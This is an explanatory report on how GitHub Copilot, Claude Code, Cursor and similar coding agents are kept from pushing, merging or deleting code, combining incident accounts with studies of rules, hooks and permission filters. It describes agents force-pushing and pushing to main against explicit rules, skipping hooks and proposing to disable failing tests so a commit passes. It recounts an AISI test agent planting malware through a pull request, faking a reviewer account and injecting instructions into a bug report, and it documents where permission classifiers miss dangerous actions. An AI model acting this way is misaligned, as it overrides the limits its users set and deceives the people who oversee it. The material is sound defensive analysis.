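So far Maria has started every task herself. With an automation, she can define a task once and have Copilot repeat it. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* gives the example of checking main for failing tests every night, attempting a fix and opening a draft pull request. An automation can run every hour, day or week, or whenever someone opens an issue, opens a pull request or pushes new commits to one. GitHub has since added comments as a trigger. Automations are available only in private and internal repositories.

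GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests and pushes to the person who created the automation. If Maria sets up the nightly task, she can't approve its pull requests, just as she can't approve her own. This applies even if she is on holiday and doesn't know what the agent did last night. Tom should therefore take her name on the pull request to mean that she is responsible for the automation, not that she has checked the code.

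Anyone with write access can create an automation. The creator chooses which tools it may use, so an automation that labels new issues doesn't need the ability to push code. By default, automations ignore events triggered by people without write access, because a stranger's bug report could otherwise both start the agent and supply its instructions, but the creator can turn this protection off. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026), the cloud agent also asks permission before each write action by default, but teams can switch to an "autopilot" mode once they trust it.

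Automations are harder to supervise than workflows. A workflow is a file in the repository, so colleagues can review changes to it in a pull request. GitHub stores automations outside the repository, and only their creator can see them, so even a repository administrator can't list them. Colleagues can see the prompt and logs of the agent sessions that an automation starts, but by then the agent has already acted. Automations are on by default wherever the cloud agent is enabled, but an organisation can disallow them.

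One automation can also set off another, for example when the first opens a pull request and the second runs on every new pull request. GitHub relies on workflow approval to stop such a chain from starting workflows as well. If an administrator has switched that approval off, the chain can presumably start them. Administrators can't see the team's automations, so anyone considering the March 2026 setting should first ask every colleague with write access which ones they have.

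By November 2026 GitHub was introducing shared automations, which a team builds and maintains together. These should help with the visibility problem. They also make attribution harder, because several people may have written the instructions, and a rule that bars only one of them from approving would still let the others approve.

### Other Copilot tools and other companies' agents

The ban on merging applies to the cloud agent, but not to every product GitHub sells as Copilot. The Copilot app, a desktop program for directing several agents at once, has a feature called Agent Merge that follows a pull request, fixes failing checks and waits until the conditions for merging are met. Developers choose which steps Copilot may take, and Help Net Security reported that these include completing the merge. The pull request must still satisfy the repository's rules, so Agent Merge would wait for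 an approval in Maria and Tom's repository. In a repository that doesn't require approval, a developer could leave the whole process to Copilot.

Copilot's command-line program, the desktop app and the Visual Studio Code editor rely on permission prompts, which can require the developer's approval before the agent runs a command. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) made an "assisted" mode generally available, in which requests that a language model classifies as clearly safe go ahead and the developer decides on the rest. The model is similar to the classifier that failed to stop the pushes in the Karakun incident. Assisted mode is a much weaker limit than a credential that can push to only one branch, because it depends on the model classifying every dangerous request correctly.

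Other companies' hosted agents have some of the same limits, but their effect depends on which account the agent uses. Claude Code on the web can also push to only one branch, but it acts through the user's account. The ordinary ban on self-approval therefore stops the person who requested the work from approving it, without a special rule. However, GitHub also has no reason to treat these pushes like an outside contributor's, so workflows would presumably start immediately, with whatever tokens and secrets they hold, as they would for the user's own commits.

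Mistral AI's Vibe Code Web also uses the user's account and relies on the repository's own branch rules. If the main branch is unprotected, those rules would not stop the agent from pushing to it, whereas Copilot's single-branch limit normally still would.

In November 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents for GitHub pull requests that keeps repairs separate from approvals. One of them, PR Steward, fixes failing checks and merge conflicts but can't approve or merge anything, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). WAM's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship* (2026) adds that PR Steward comments after every push on what it changed and how to undo it. These comments are useful because the agent may be working on someone else's branch.

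A second agent, Claude Approvals, can approve changes under a policy that the team writes in ordinary language and stores as a file in the repository. It may approve routine changes automatically and refer others to a person. If the team also lets GitHub merge pull requests automatically once their conditions are met, a change can reach main without a person having looked at it. The policy file then matters as much as the code-owners file, and a team would be wise to require a person's approval for any change to the policy. Anthropic recommends starting with one repository and with the agent in an observe-only mode.

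The Tech Portal also reports Anthropic's results from using Ship on many of its own pull requests. The Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests between June and September, and the share of changes it later reverted fell by over 40%. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures. Even if accurate, they don't isolate the effect of automatic approval, because the team's models and other tools may have changed over the same months.

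GitHub and Anthropic both prevent the agent that writes or repairs code from approving it, but both now sell another agent that can approve code. An administrator who reads that "the agent cannot approve or merge" has to check which agent this means.

None of the cloud agent's limits would apply if Maria ran a coding agent on her laptop with her own login. Its pushes would start the workflows without anyone's permission, and it could mark a pull request as ready and merge it. In Maria and Tom's repository, the required approval and check would still apply to the merge, unless Maria's account could bypass them.

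## Reported breakages and the controls in place at the time

Nearly all the breakages that developers have publicly described involved an agent running on somebody's own machine, outside those limits. Their accounts are on blogs, forums and the agent makers' bug trackers, and few list the server settings in force. The Karakun incident of August 2026 is the best documented, because the developer went back over each step afterwards.

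### How a test emptied two main branches

At the end of a routine update of the packages that some projects depend on, the Karakun developer had asked Claude Code for a script to clean up a build configuration file. The file was in YAML, a text format in which a misplaced space can make the whole file invalid. The script had a bug and produced invalid YAML.

Claude wrote a unit test, which runs one small part of a program by itself, that should have caught the bug. The test had to import the script to reach its functions, but importing the script also started its real work. Running the test therefore cloned two repositories, wrote the invalid configuration into both, committed it and pushed it to both main branches. Claude noticed a failing build only after both pushes.

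Claude then tried to undo the two commits in shallow clones, which are copies of a repository that download quickly because they contain only the latest commit. Reverting a commit in a shallow clone can go badly wrong. A revert applies the opposite of the commit's changes, and Git works out those changes by comparing the commit's snapshot with the previous one, which a shallow clone lacks.

The shallow clone of the smaller repository didn't contain the bad commit's predecessor, so git treated the bad commit as the first in the project's history, the one that had created all 151 files. Reverting it therefore deleted all 151. In a full clone, git would have compared the commit with its predecessor and found one changed file, and the revert would have restored the old configuration and left the other 150 files alone. In the other repository, the revert deleted 723 files for the same reason.

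Git reported success both times because the command had run as specified. Claude had chosen a form of revert that pauses before committing so that the user can inspect the result, but it committed without inspecting it. A one-line summary of the staged changes would have shown every file about to be deleted.

Claude restored both branches from full clones before telling the developer what had happened, but it had not checked whether its pushes had triggered the Vercel deployment.

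A build failed in both stages of the incident, but only after main had changed. One failed build alerted Claude to the invalid configuration, and another kept the empty repository off the live site. The developer argues that pull requests would have stopped both changes, even if they merged automatically once the checks passed. That seems right, because much the same builds would have run before the merge, and no human reviewer would have been needed. But this would have worked only if those builds were required checks and the developer's login, which Claude was using, had no bypass permission.

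### Why the command filter let it through

The filter was Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic describes as having two layers. One scans what Claude reads for injected instructions, and the other checks what Claude does and is meant to stop dangerous actions that don't match the user's intent. Anthropic built it after incidents in which the model was "overeager" and took initiatives the user didn't want.

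The Karakun incident doesn't fit that description well. The developer had asked for the script, testing it was sensible, and repairing a broken build was an obvious next step. The commands imported a module, reverted a commit, committed the result and pushed it. The revert would have been the correct repair in a full clone, but it was destructive here because the clone was missing history, which can't be seen in the text of the command. Counting the files about to be deleted would have revealed the problem without any judgement about intent.

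The filter can still be useful. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic says that auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three break-ins that it first disclosed from its models' cybersecurity tests in 2026. Those involved actions such as taking credentials from a company's systems, which are easier to recognise as harmful than a revert. The developer had found the filter cautious in everyday use and treated the model and the filter as two layers of safety. In this case both missed the problem because neither checked the result.

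Two weeks later, in another repository, Claude edited its latest commit and pushed it with the more careful form of force push. Git rejected the push because the remote branch did not match the local copy's last record of it. Instead of fetching the branch to find out why, Claude immediately retried with a plain force push, which succeeded. Nothing was lost, because the push replaced only Claude's own earlier commit.

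The more careful form of force push blocked one command, but it protects the remote branch only if the caller chooses to use it, and the agent was free to use the ordinary form instead. A server rule against force pushes on that branch would have blocked both attempts to replace history. Many teams don't apply such rules to working branches, where people regularly tidy their commits, so the rule might not have covered this one.

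### The deletions that came back

*When an Agent Deletes Itself* (Bob, 2026) describes a commit that deleted 11,632 files, or 1.3 million lines. The post is written in the voice of Bob, a coding agent that runs in unattended sessions. The repository held nearly everything the agent worked with, including its task list, journal and store of knowledge. A person named Erik looks after it.

In March 2026 Bob was adding a small feature and had a local hook that checked for unusually large commits. The program that ran Bob's hooks set unfinished changes aside before each check and restored them afterwards. Bob says a bug in this step made git record thousands of files as deleted although they were still on disk, and that a command to stage all changes then picked up the deletions. The last part is doubtful, since staging everything normally puts files that exist on disk back into the next commit.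 The account is more convincing on why the hook didn't stop the commit. The hook ran only when Bob committed, with no second check before the push, and its filter missed this type of deletion. The script also skipped every check and reported success if the program that ran the hooks was missing, though this didn't matter here.

The commit reached the remote's master branch (an older name for main). Erik reset the branch to the last good commit with a force push, but Bob's copy still contained the bad commits, and Bob's next scheduled session pushed them again.

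Erik had moved the remote back from the deletion commit, D, to the good commit, G. Bob's copy still ended at D, which descends from G, so Git accepted Bob's push as new work on top of G. Git keeps no record on the branch that someone removed D on purpose. A rule against force pushes would not block the agent's push, because it is not a force push.

Erik had to reset the branch a second time and also reset Bob's copy, which required switching off branch protection. So some protection had been in force, and it blocked Erik's repair after letting the agent's deletions through, as GitHub's default settings would. A team in this position could give the person who makes repairs a bypass permission that the agent's account lacks, so that an emergency repair doesn't require removing the protection for everyone.

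Bob then added three local guards. The first counts staged deletions of files that are actually missing from the disk. The second scans every commit in a push and rejects any that deletes more than 50 files. The third blocks a push if the remote branch has moved backwards since the agent last checked it, which would have caught the second push. Bob counts it as an advantage that none of this required server changes, but relying on local guards is also a weakness, since this incident began when a local hook failed.

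Requiring a pull request on the server might have stopped both pushes, depending on what Bob could merge. An earlier post on the same blog, *Earning Merge Authority*, explains that Bob could merge its own pull requests in three categories after five layers of checks. The post justifies this with Bob's record of more than 1,700 sessions, in which people had accepted 98.6% of its pull requests. The deletions apparently went straight to master, so the checks never applied to them. The record was also poor evidence about this risk, because it measured how often people accepted Bob's proposed changes, while the deletions came from a faulty tool and a direct push that nobody had reviewed.

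### Pushes that a written rule had forbidden

The Karakun developer had no written rule against pushing to main when the first incident happened. Other developers had such a rule, and their agents pushed to main anyway.

Xinbenlv's January 2026 report, *Cursor agent force-pushed despite explicit "ask for permission" rules*, describes an incident with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, here running a Claude model. The project's rules required the agent to ask before every git operation. Xinbenlv asked it to restack a chain of pull requests, which means rebuilding each branch on the updated one below, and to resolve any conflicts. The agent resolved the conflict correctly and then force-pushed without asking. It also told git to skip the local hooks.

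When challenged, the agent replied that a force push is expected after this kind of rebuilding. Xinbenlv found that reasonable, but wanted the chance to decide. The agent was right about git, since rebuilt commits no longer descend from the old ones and an ordinary push would fail. A branch rule against force pushes would have blocked the task itself, and a local hook asking for confirmation would not have run.

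One commenter suggested making the agent's program hold such commands until the user approves them. Another kept a login key on a hardware token that needs a touch before each commit or push. This control doesn't depend on the agent's instructions or on hooks, because the agent can't log in to push without the touch. But it doesn't show the owner what is in the push, so someone who touches the token out of habit would gain little. The same commenter had stopped using another agent, OpenCode, after it tried to commit and force-push when asked only to look into a possible bug.

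Cursor's forum has similar reports from before and after this one. In *Critical Bug Report*, dated 12 October 2025, a user asked the agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fix a Python import error. The agent fixed it, then committed and pushed despite a stored instruction never to commit unless asked. The user stopped the agent and undid the work by hand, which included a force push. On a branch with GitHub's default protection, the server would have accepted the agent's push and rejected the user's force push, as it did with Bob's.

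*Agent commits on its own without my express instruction*, from about December 2025, reports a failure under a stricter rule, in which each permission to commit covered only one commit. The agent still amended the latest commit on main, which was already deployed, in the middle of unfinished work. Amending replaces a commit with a new version, so the change could have reached the server's main branch only through a force push. The user reported no force push, and a protected branch would have blocked one by default. The local copy would still have been in a confusing state.

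*Committing and pushing when asked not to* describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which DaveAWRE told an agent running Grok 4.5 to "Do it and let me review." The agent committed the change and pushed it to an existing pull request. A member of Cursor's staff agreed that the model had misread the request, but noted that a change can also be reviewed in a pull request. The suggested remedy was a rule to commit and push only when asked, which DaveAWRE already had. The push did less harm than it might have because the branch's changes still had to go through a pull request before reaching main.

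Tech Trenches describes the same experience in 2026. After an agent pushed without permission, the writer added a rule against it, in capitals, to a file the agent reads at the start of every session, but the agent pushed again. The writer took the blame for giving the agent push rights and a sentence telling it not to use them, when "only one of those two was enforced."

These reports involve models from two companies. In each case, the agent treated a push as the natural end of the job. None of the users reports lasting damage to a shared branch, probably partly because the agents mostly pushed work the user had asked for. The written rules probably contributed little.

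### Approvals that nobody read, and tests that nobody ran

A prompt that asks the user before a command runs is a stronger control than a written rule, but it depends on the user reading the command. In *Cursor deleted my project all scripts without any alert*, posted by June 2025, a user asked Cursor's agent to push a finished project to GitHub. The ordinary push failed, the agent force-pushed to main, and the user could then see no files there. The user's description suggests that the editor displayed the command, and the user admits to not checking it properly, having asked only for a push. As in the second Karakun case, Git's rejection gave useful information about the state of the remote, and the agent responded by forcing the push. GitHub's default protection would have refused the forced push whether or not the user read the command.

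A required check can fail to protect a branch in a similar way. *Claude Code* (2025) describes a project with failing integration tests, which check that the parts of a system work together. Claude proposed temporarily disabling them so that it could commit. If it had pushed that commit, a required check might still have passed on the remaining tests. The developer added a hook that blocks a commit if any test is disabled or fails.

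People who work alone often have weaker protection because nobody else can approve their changes. In *The Mistake That Made This Necessary* (2025), a repository owner describes looking for settings that would make it impossible to repeat an agent's mistake on main. The owner first required one approval from someone other than the author of the change, which blocked all work. The owner then settled on requiring a pull request but no approval, blocking force pushes and adding local hooks.

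Those settings don't guarantee that a person has read anything, but they would have changed the outcome of the incidents above in which an agent pushed directly to main. Together with required checks, they come close to what the Karakun developer thinks would have prevented both bad pushes. This combination seems better for a solo owner than requiring an approval that nobody can give.

### Losses before anything reached the server

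Some of the worst losses involve uncommitted work. In *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, yurukusa (2026) counts three reports on Anthropic's issue tracker between 25 April and 8 May 2026. In each, Claude Code had destroyed a user's uncommitted changes with a git command. The reporters used different operating systems and software versions. Yurukusa makes a safety tool for this problem and so has an interest in drawing attention to it, but other people wrote the reports.

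A user of Cursor's Composer model described a similar loss in *Bug Report* (2025). The user had asked the agent to add an option that disables commits to GitHub. The agent edited several files without the approval that its instructions required, and overwrote uncommitted work.

No branch rule could have prevented these losses, because the server never had the files. Git's history couldn't restore the files either, so these losses are harder to repair than the Karakun deletions. Frequent commits to the developer's own branch, pushed to the remote, would have left copies to restore from. A strict ban on unrequested commits can therefore put more work at risk, because it leaves more of it uncommitted, where git can't recover it.

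### A maintainer who refused

The clearest reported case of a control that worked comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

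In the most serious sequence of events, between 25 and 28 July, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the project as myNetwork. The agent had found that the project developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records. It wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's projects would give it control of its target.

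The agent opened a pull request containing a malware dropper, which is code that installs a harmful program. Sinan Can Demir, a University of Texas at Dallas student with no role in the test, noticed it and warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code to look harmless, claimed that the dangerous part was left over from private testing and kept urging the maintainer to merge. A second account, which the agent had also created, then claimed to have reviewed the change independently. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

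AISI credits human review and good security practice, but warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant instead of on a reliable technical barrier. The details support this. AISI's summary says a human maintainer caught the code, while SC Media reports that the warning came from an outsider who happened to look closely and nearly decided not to raise it, and a busier project might not have had anyone reading that closely.

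The agent couldn't merge its own pull request, because a new GitHub account has no write access to someone else's repository. Praise from the second account couldn't count as a required approval for the same reason. The agent therefore needed someone with permission to merge. According to SC Media, it also sent emails with malicious downloads to try to steal GitHub credentials and merge the change itself, and it hid instructions in a bug report to manipulate the developer's own Claude Code. If either attempt had worked, the agent would have been acting through a trusted account, and the server might have accepted the merge.

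Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic published further investigations in October. Anthropic called the agent's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty." It also found that Mythos 5 had acted outside the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. AISI still had no evidence of real-world harm.

This case is only partly comparable to the others. The agent was attacking a stranger's project in a test of its attacking ability, under conditions that ordinary customers don't get, whereas the Karakun agent was making mistakes in a project it was supposed to help. The case is good evidence that refusing write access to unknown contributors is useful, but we can infer much less from it about a colleague's agent that already has write access.

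### Why refused pushes are missing from the record

Damaging mistakes are far more common in public reports than they would be in an unbiased sample of agents' mistakes, because developers are more likely to write about a push that empties main than one the server refuses. When the server refuses a push, the developer sees an error message and the agent opens a pull request instead.

Nobody has published real figures, but an invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose agents push to protected main branches by mistake 1,000 times. The server refuses 950 of these pushes, and a bypass permission lets the other 50 through. If developers report one in ten of the breakages and one in a thousand of the refusals, readers will find five breakages and about one refusal. Branch protection would appear to fail five times out of six, although it had failed one time in twenty.

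A blocked action may be reported as a bug. In *Agent cannot run gh merge/write commands*, a Cursor user complained in 2026 that the agent couldn't merge a pull request that was ready and had passed its checks. The editor showed no approval request, and the command ended without a result. A staff member replied that the command had most likely never run. It is unclear whether a permission control or a bug stopped it. The user wanted the merge and so reported the failure on the bug forum, but a team worried about unapproved merges might have welcomed the same outcome.

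Some failures are missing too. A company may keep an embarrassing breakage private, and a mistake an agent makes through a person's account can look like that person's own. Missing controls are also easier to identify after a breakage, when the owner has a reason to look, than in the many repositories where the same gap has not yet caused harm.

The reports vary in quality. 孫昊, in *Concurrent autoiter sessions force-pushed each other*, says that two agent sessions pushed to main at about the same time in 2026 and that the second overwrote four files of the first one's work. The commands in the post are ordinary pushes, and git would have rejected the second push because it lacked the first session's commits. Either one session used a force push that the post doesn't mention, or something else removed the files. The post also advertises a paid guide. Work may well have disappeared, but it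 isn't possible to tell from the account which control would have saved it.

*Critical Bug Report* refers to its author as "the user", lists the assistant's errors at length and seems to be partly written by an AI model. The push may have happened as described, but the report's explanations of why the agent ignored the stored instruction are guesses.

Case reports can still establish that something is possible, and a detailed one can show how. The shallow-clone revert and the second push of Bob's deletions are convincing because anyone can follow the steps in git to the reported result. The reports can't show how often agents break written rules or how often a server stops them. AISI could give a rate for its agents only because it had a transcript of every run, including those where nothing went wrong.

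| Incident | Agent | Control present | What stopped or limited the damage | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two main branches emptied, August 2026 | Claude Code | Command filter; no branch protection | A failed build kept the old site up; full clones allowed a repair | Karakun: first-hand and detailed |
| Rejected push then forced, two weeks later | Claude Code | Git's check in the careful form of force push | The push replaced only the agent's own commit | Karakun: first-hand, brief |
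| 11,632 files deleted, then deleted again, March 2026 | Bob | Local size check; branch protection that accepted ordinary pushes | A person reset the branch twice | Bob: detailed, in the agent's voice; part of the cause is doubtful |
| Force push without asking, January 2026 | Cursor with Claude | Written rule | No damage reported | xinbenlv: first-hand forum post |
| Unrequested push, October 2025 | Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stored instruction | The user stopped the agent and undid the push | *Critical Bug Report*: seems partly AI-written |
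| Deployed commit amended, about December 2025 | Cursor, probably with Claude | Written rule | No push of the amended commit reported | *Agent commits on its own without my express instruction*: first-hand, few details |
| Push after "let me review", summer 2026 | Cursor with Grok 4.5 | Written rule | The push went to a pull request's branch | DaveAWRE: first-hand, with a staff reply |
| Two unrequested pushes, 2026 | Not named | Written rule, before the second push only | No damage reported | Tech Trenches: first-hand, brief |
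| Forced push to main, by June 2025 | Cursor | Apparently a command prompt, which the user didn't check | Nothing reported | *Cursor deleted my project all scripts without any alert*: first-hand but unclear |
| Four files overwritten, about May 2026 | Two parallel sessions | None reported | The agent rewrote the files from its session | 孫昊: promotional; stated cause doubtful |
| Malicious pull request, July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | No write access; a maintainer's decision | A student's warning and the maintainer's refusal | AISI: official investigation; SC Media adds press detail |

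## Tests of written rules, local hooks and permission filters

An experiment can show how often a written rule fails, because the experimenter counts every run. After two of his main branches were emptied, the Karakun developer replayed the events in throwaway repositories, using an agent that had no one to answer its questions.

### A pull-request rule under pressure

The first replay repeated the original task, the clean-up script, with no rules. In all five runs, the agent checked its output before committing and wrote a script that did nothing when imported. The developer then deleted two rules that had required this. Five runs are weak evidence for that decision, because an agent that made the old mistake in one attempt out of five would still avoid it in all five runs about a third of the time.

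The developer next tested the rule they were relying on. With no git rules, the agent pushed a routine change straight to main, but it created a branch when a rule required changes to main to go through a pull request. The developer gives no counts for these two conditions.

He then gave the agent the same task framed as an emergency. In this scenario, production was down, a bad commit on main had broken the build, the team was blocked and the fix was needed at once. In 2 of 7 runs, the agent pushed the fix to main despite the rule. Both pushes were correct reverts that the agent had verified. By the developer's account, the agent had read the rule and decided that the emergency justified an exception.

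Many teams would let a person do the same during an outage, but here the agent made the exception itself. The quality of these two fixes is only limited reassurance, because the push that emptied the branches was also meant as a repair.

### How much seven runs can show

Two pushes in seven runs is a rate of 29%, but the agent's true rate could be very different. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The exact method sets the lower limit at the rate where two or more pushes in seven runs would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit at the rate where two or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

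- Lower end: 1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.037
- Upper end: (1 − p)⁷ + 7p(1 − p)⁶ + 21p²(1 − p)⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.710

So the agent might break the rule in as few as one in 27 such emergencies, or in more than two in three. The interval accounts only for chance, not for one developer having written the rule, invented the emergency and judged the results. A differently worded emergency might also give a different rate.

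The runs show that the rate isn't zero, which a single push would have been enough to show. That may be all a team needs to know when deciding whether to rely on an instruction file alone. The developer admits that the sample is small and calls the file "the cheap layer, never the mechanism."

### Larger studies of instruction files

None of the larger studies measures how often agents break a ban on pushing to main, but several test related rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 instructions from real projects against commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. On average, the agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

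These figures, from November 2026, are rough. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and scripts checked whether commits followed them. The researchers inspected 94 of the scripts and found that only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. The study also covers only instructions whose effect shows in a commit, so it would exclude a rule such as "ask before you push".

Some rules fail because the agent never reads them. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 on 500 tasks, for a total of 8,000 runs. Agents that received only the address of a project's guidelines tried to open them in 28.9% of runs, and followed 60% to 63% of the git conventions that applied, such as how to word a commit message. When the researchers put the rules in a local file and told the agents to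 read it, they followed 87% to 90%.

A team can largely solve that problem by putting its rules in a file that the agent loads automatically. But the Karakun agent broke its rule after reading it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, July 2026) suggests why some rules are harder to follow than others. It tested agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 106 issues from 49 repositories. Some of the repositories' rules add a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, while others require restraint, either by banning AI contributions or by reserving a critical step for a person.

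When a rule required an extra step, the agents followed it without prompting in 4% to 92% of runs, depending on the rule and the model. They never followed a rule that required restraint. Even when a file that the agents loaded automatically quoted the ban, GPT-5.5 declined the work in only 3 of 30 runs, and the other models never did. The result for reserved steps is weaker because it rests on nine or ten runs per agent. Yang and colleagues note that zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate of up to 34%.

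A rule to use a pull request is probably one of the easier rules for an agent to follow, because it leaves the agent another way to finish the job. "Ask before merging" and "stop if a push fails" require the agent to leave the job unfinished, so agents may well break them more often than the rule in the Karakun runs.

Agents can follow a rule too closely when it doesn't hinder their task. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), an October study, gave Claude Code and Codex CLI an AGENTS.md file that no longer matched the project. Only 7.5% of Claude Code's choices and 0.8% of Codex's agreed with the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to fit the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that agreed with the existing code to 94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3%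 for Codex.

The Karakun developer keeps his rules short, partly because every line takes up space in the agent's context. The best evidence on length doesn't show that this helps. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, May 2026) tested a trivial rule, to begin every function with a marker comment, in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. Compliance didn't detectably change between files of 25 and 500 lines, or with the rule's position in the file. But the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function in a session, though the decline was uneven. If rules about git behave the same way, an agent is more likely to break them when it pushes at the end of a long task. The developer's other reason for brevity, that a short rule leaves less room to read an exception into it, hasn't been tested.

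A user's request can also override a standing rule. The benchmark paper *OctoBench* (January 2026) describes two cases in which the system prompt prohibited destructive git operations but the user asked for one. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and ChatGLM-4.6 both took some precautions, then discarded the commits as requested. These two examples don't show how often this happens.

Agents often change the wrong thing when a request is vague, even where no rule is involved. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model in July 2026, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. The 69 kinds of task included deleting stale branches and reverting a bad commit. The agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. When they acted, they hit a wrong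 target 9.6% of the time if the request named its target exactly, and 75.1% of the time if it used the vaguest wording. Wording that placed the task on a shared or production system barely changed how often they acted. Giving an agent the exact name of the branch to delete therefore seems more useful than warning it to be careful.

### A hook that recognises an agent

A pre-push hook would have caught the push hidden in the Karakun agent's test because git itself runs the hook, while a command filter checks only the command that launched the test.

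The developer's hook recognises an agent by an environment variable, a named value that a program passes to every program it starts. Claude Code and Codex each set one. The agent's program starts the test, the test starts the script, the script runs git and git runs the hook, so the hook inherits the variable. If the hook finds it, the hook refuses a push to main.

The hook also blocks a force push if the local branch has never included the commit now at the tip of the remote branch, because the push would discard that work. It checks this in the reflog, git's local record of where the branch has been. The check covers a gap in `--force-with-lease`, git's safer form of force push, which can still overwrite new remote commits after a background fetch.

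With the hook installed, the developer reran the emergency scenario six times. Each time, the agent pushed its fix to a branch and waited for approval. These runs alone are weak evidence, because if the hook had no effect and the agent kept breaking the rule in two runs out of seven, there would still be a 13% chance of six clean runs. The 22 automated checks published with the hook, which make real pushes to throwaway repositories, are better evidence that it refuses pushes.

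The runs are more useful for showing whether an agent will respect the hook. The developer had built in a setting that lets the owner approve a single push, and the agent could switch it on too. He tested whether it would in 12 more emergencies, in three variants. In the first, nobody mentioned the setting. In the second, CLAUDE.md reserved it for the owner. In the third, the agent was also told that the owner was on a flight, couldn't be reached and gave it full authority. The agent never used the setting. When it knew about the setting, it told the developer and left the decision to him. In one run, it replied that blanket authority didn't seem to cover "the one control designed to survive it".

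| Emergency runs | Pushes to main | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pull-request rule only | 2 of 7 | 4% to 71% |
| Hook installed | 0 of 6 | 0% to 46% |
| Hook installed, owner's exception tested | 0 of 12 | 0% to 26% |

The developer explains the difference by saying that pushing in an emergency is a judgement call, while bypassing the hook takes a deliberate act. That is plausible, but agents do sometimes bypass hooks. The Cursor agent in xinbenlv's report skipped the local hooks during an ordinary task.

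For this reason, the developer describes the marker and the exception as conventions and says the hook "is not a wall". The hook runs on the agent's own machine with no more authority than the agent, so it works only as long as the agent leaves it alone.

### The error rates of a permission filter

Claude Code's auto mode, the filter that let the Karakun pushes through, is a language model that judges another model's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the filter's error rates when running on Sonnet 4.6, and gu-log (2026) summarised the results in late March 2026. The filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

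The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure here but also the least precise, since it corresponds to about nine misses and has an exact confidence interval of 8% to 30%. Anthropic also accepted a higher miss rate to make the filter tolerable to work with. The fast first stage missed only 6.6% of these dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, so Anthropic added a slower second stage that reconsiders each block, which let more dangerous actions through.

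In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission for a force push.

The default rules tell the filter to block pushes that bypass review by going directly to main. That rule may not have seemed to apply to the Karakun pushes, because those branches had no review to bypass. The filter receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the commands' output so that injected text can't influence the filter. Even if Claude had displayed the list of 723 files about to disappear, the filter wouldn't have received it.

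An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, produced far worse figures. It used 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, which led to 253 actions, and branch clean-up was one of its four types of task. According to a secondary summary, BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode with Sonnet 4.6 missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones.

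The 81% figure overstates the risk to branches. BestHub adds that 93 of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the filter, and a file edit can't push anything by itself. The filter missed 70.3% of the actions that reached it. That is still four times Anthropic's figure, probably because the prompts were written to be ambiguous and another model, with some human checking, labeled which actions were dangerous.

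In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares auto mode with the permission prompts it replaces. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the time.

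Anthropic sells the product, and people in a test environment had less reason to be careful than with their own code, but these reasons don't easily explain so wide a gap. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through. The test commands were also chosen to look dangerous, and the ones in the Karakun incident did not look dangerous.

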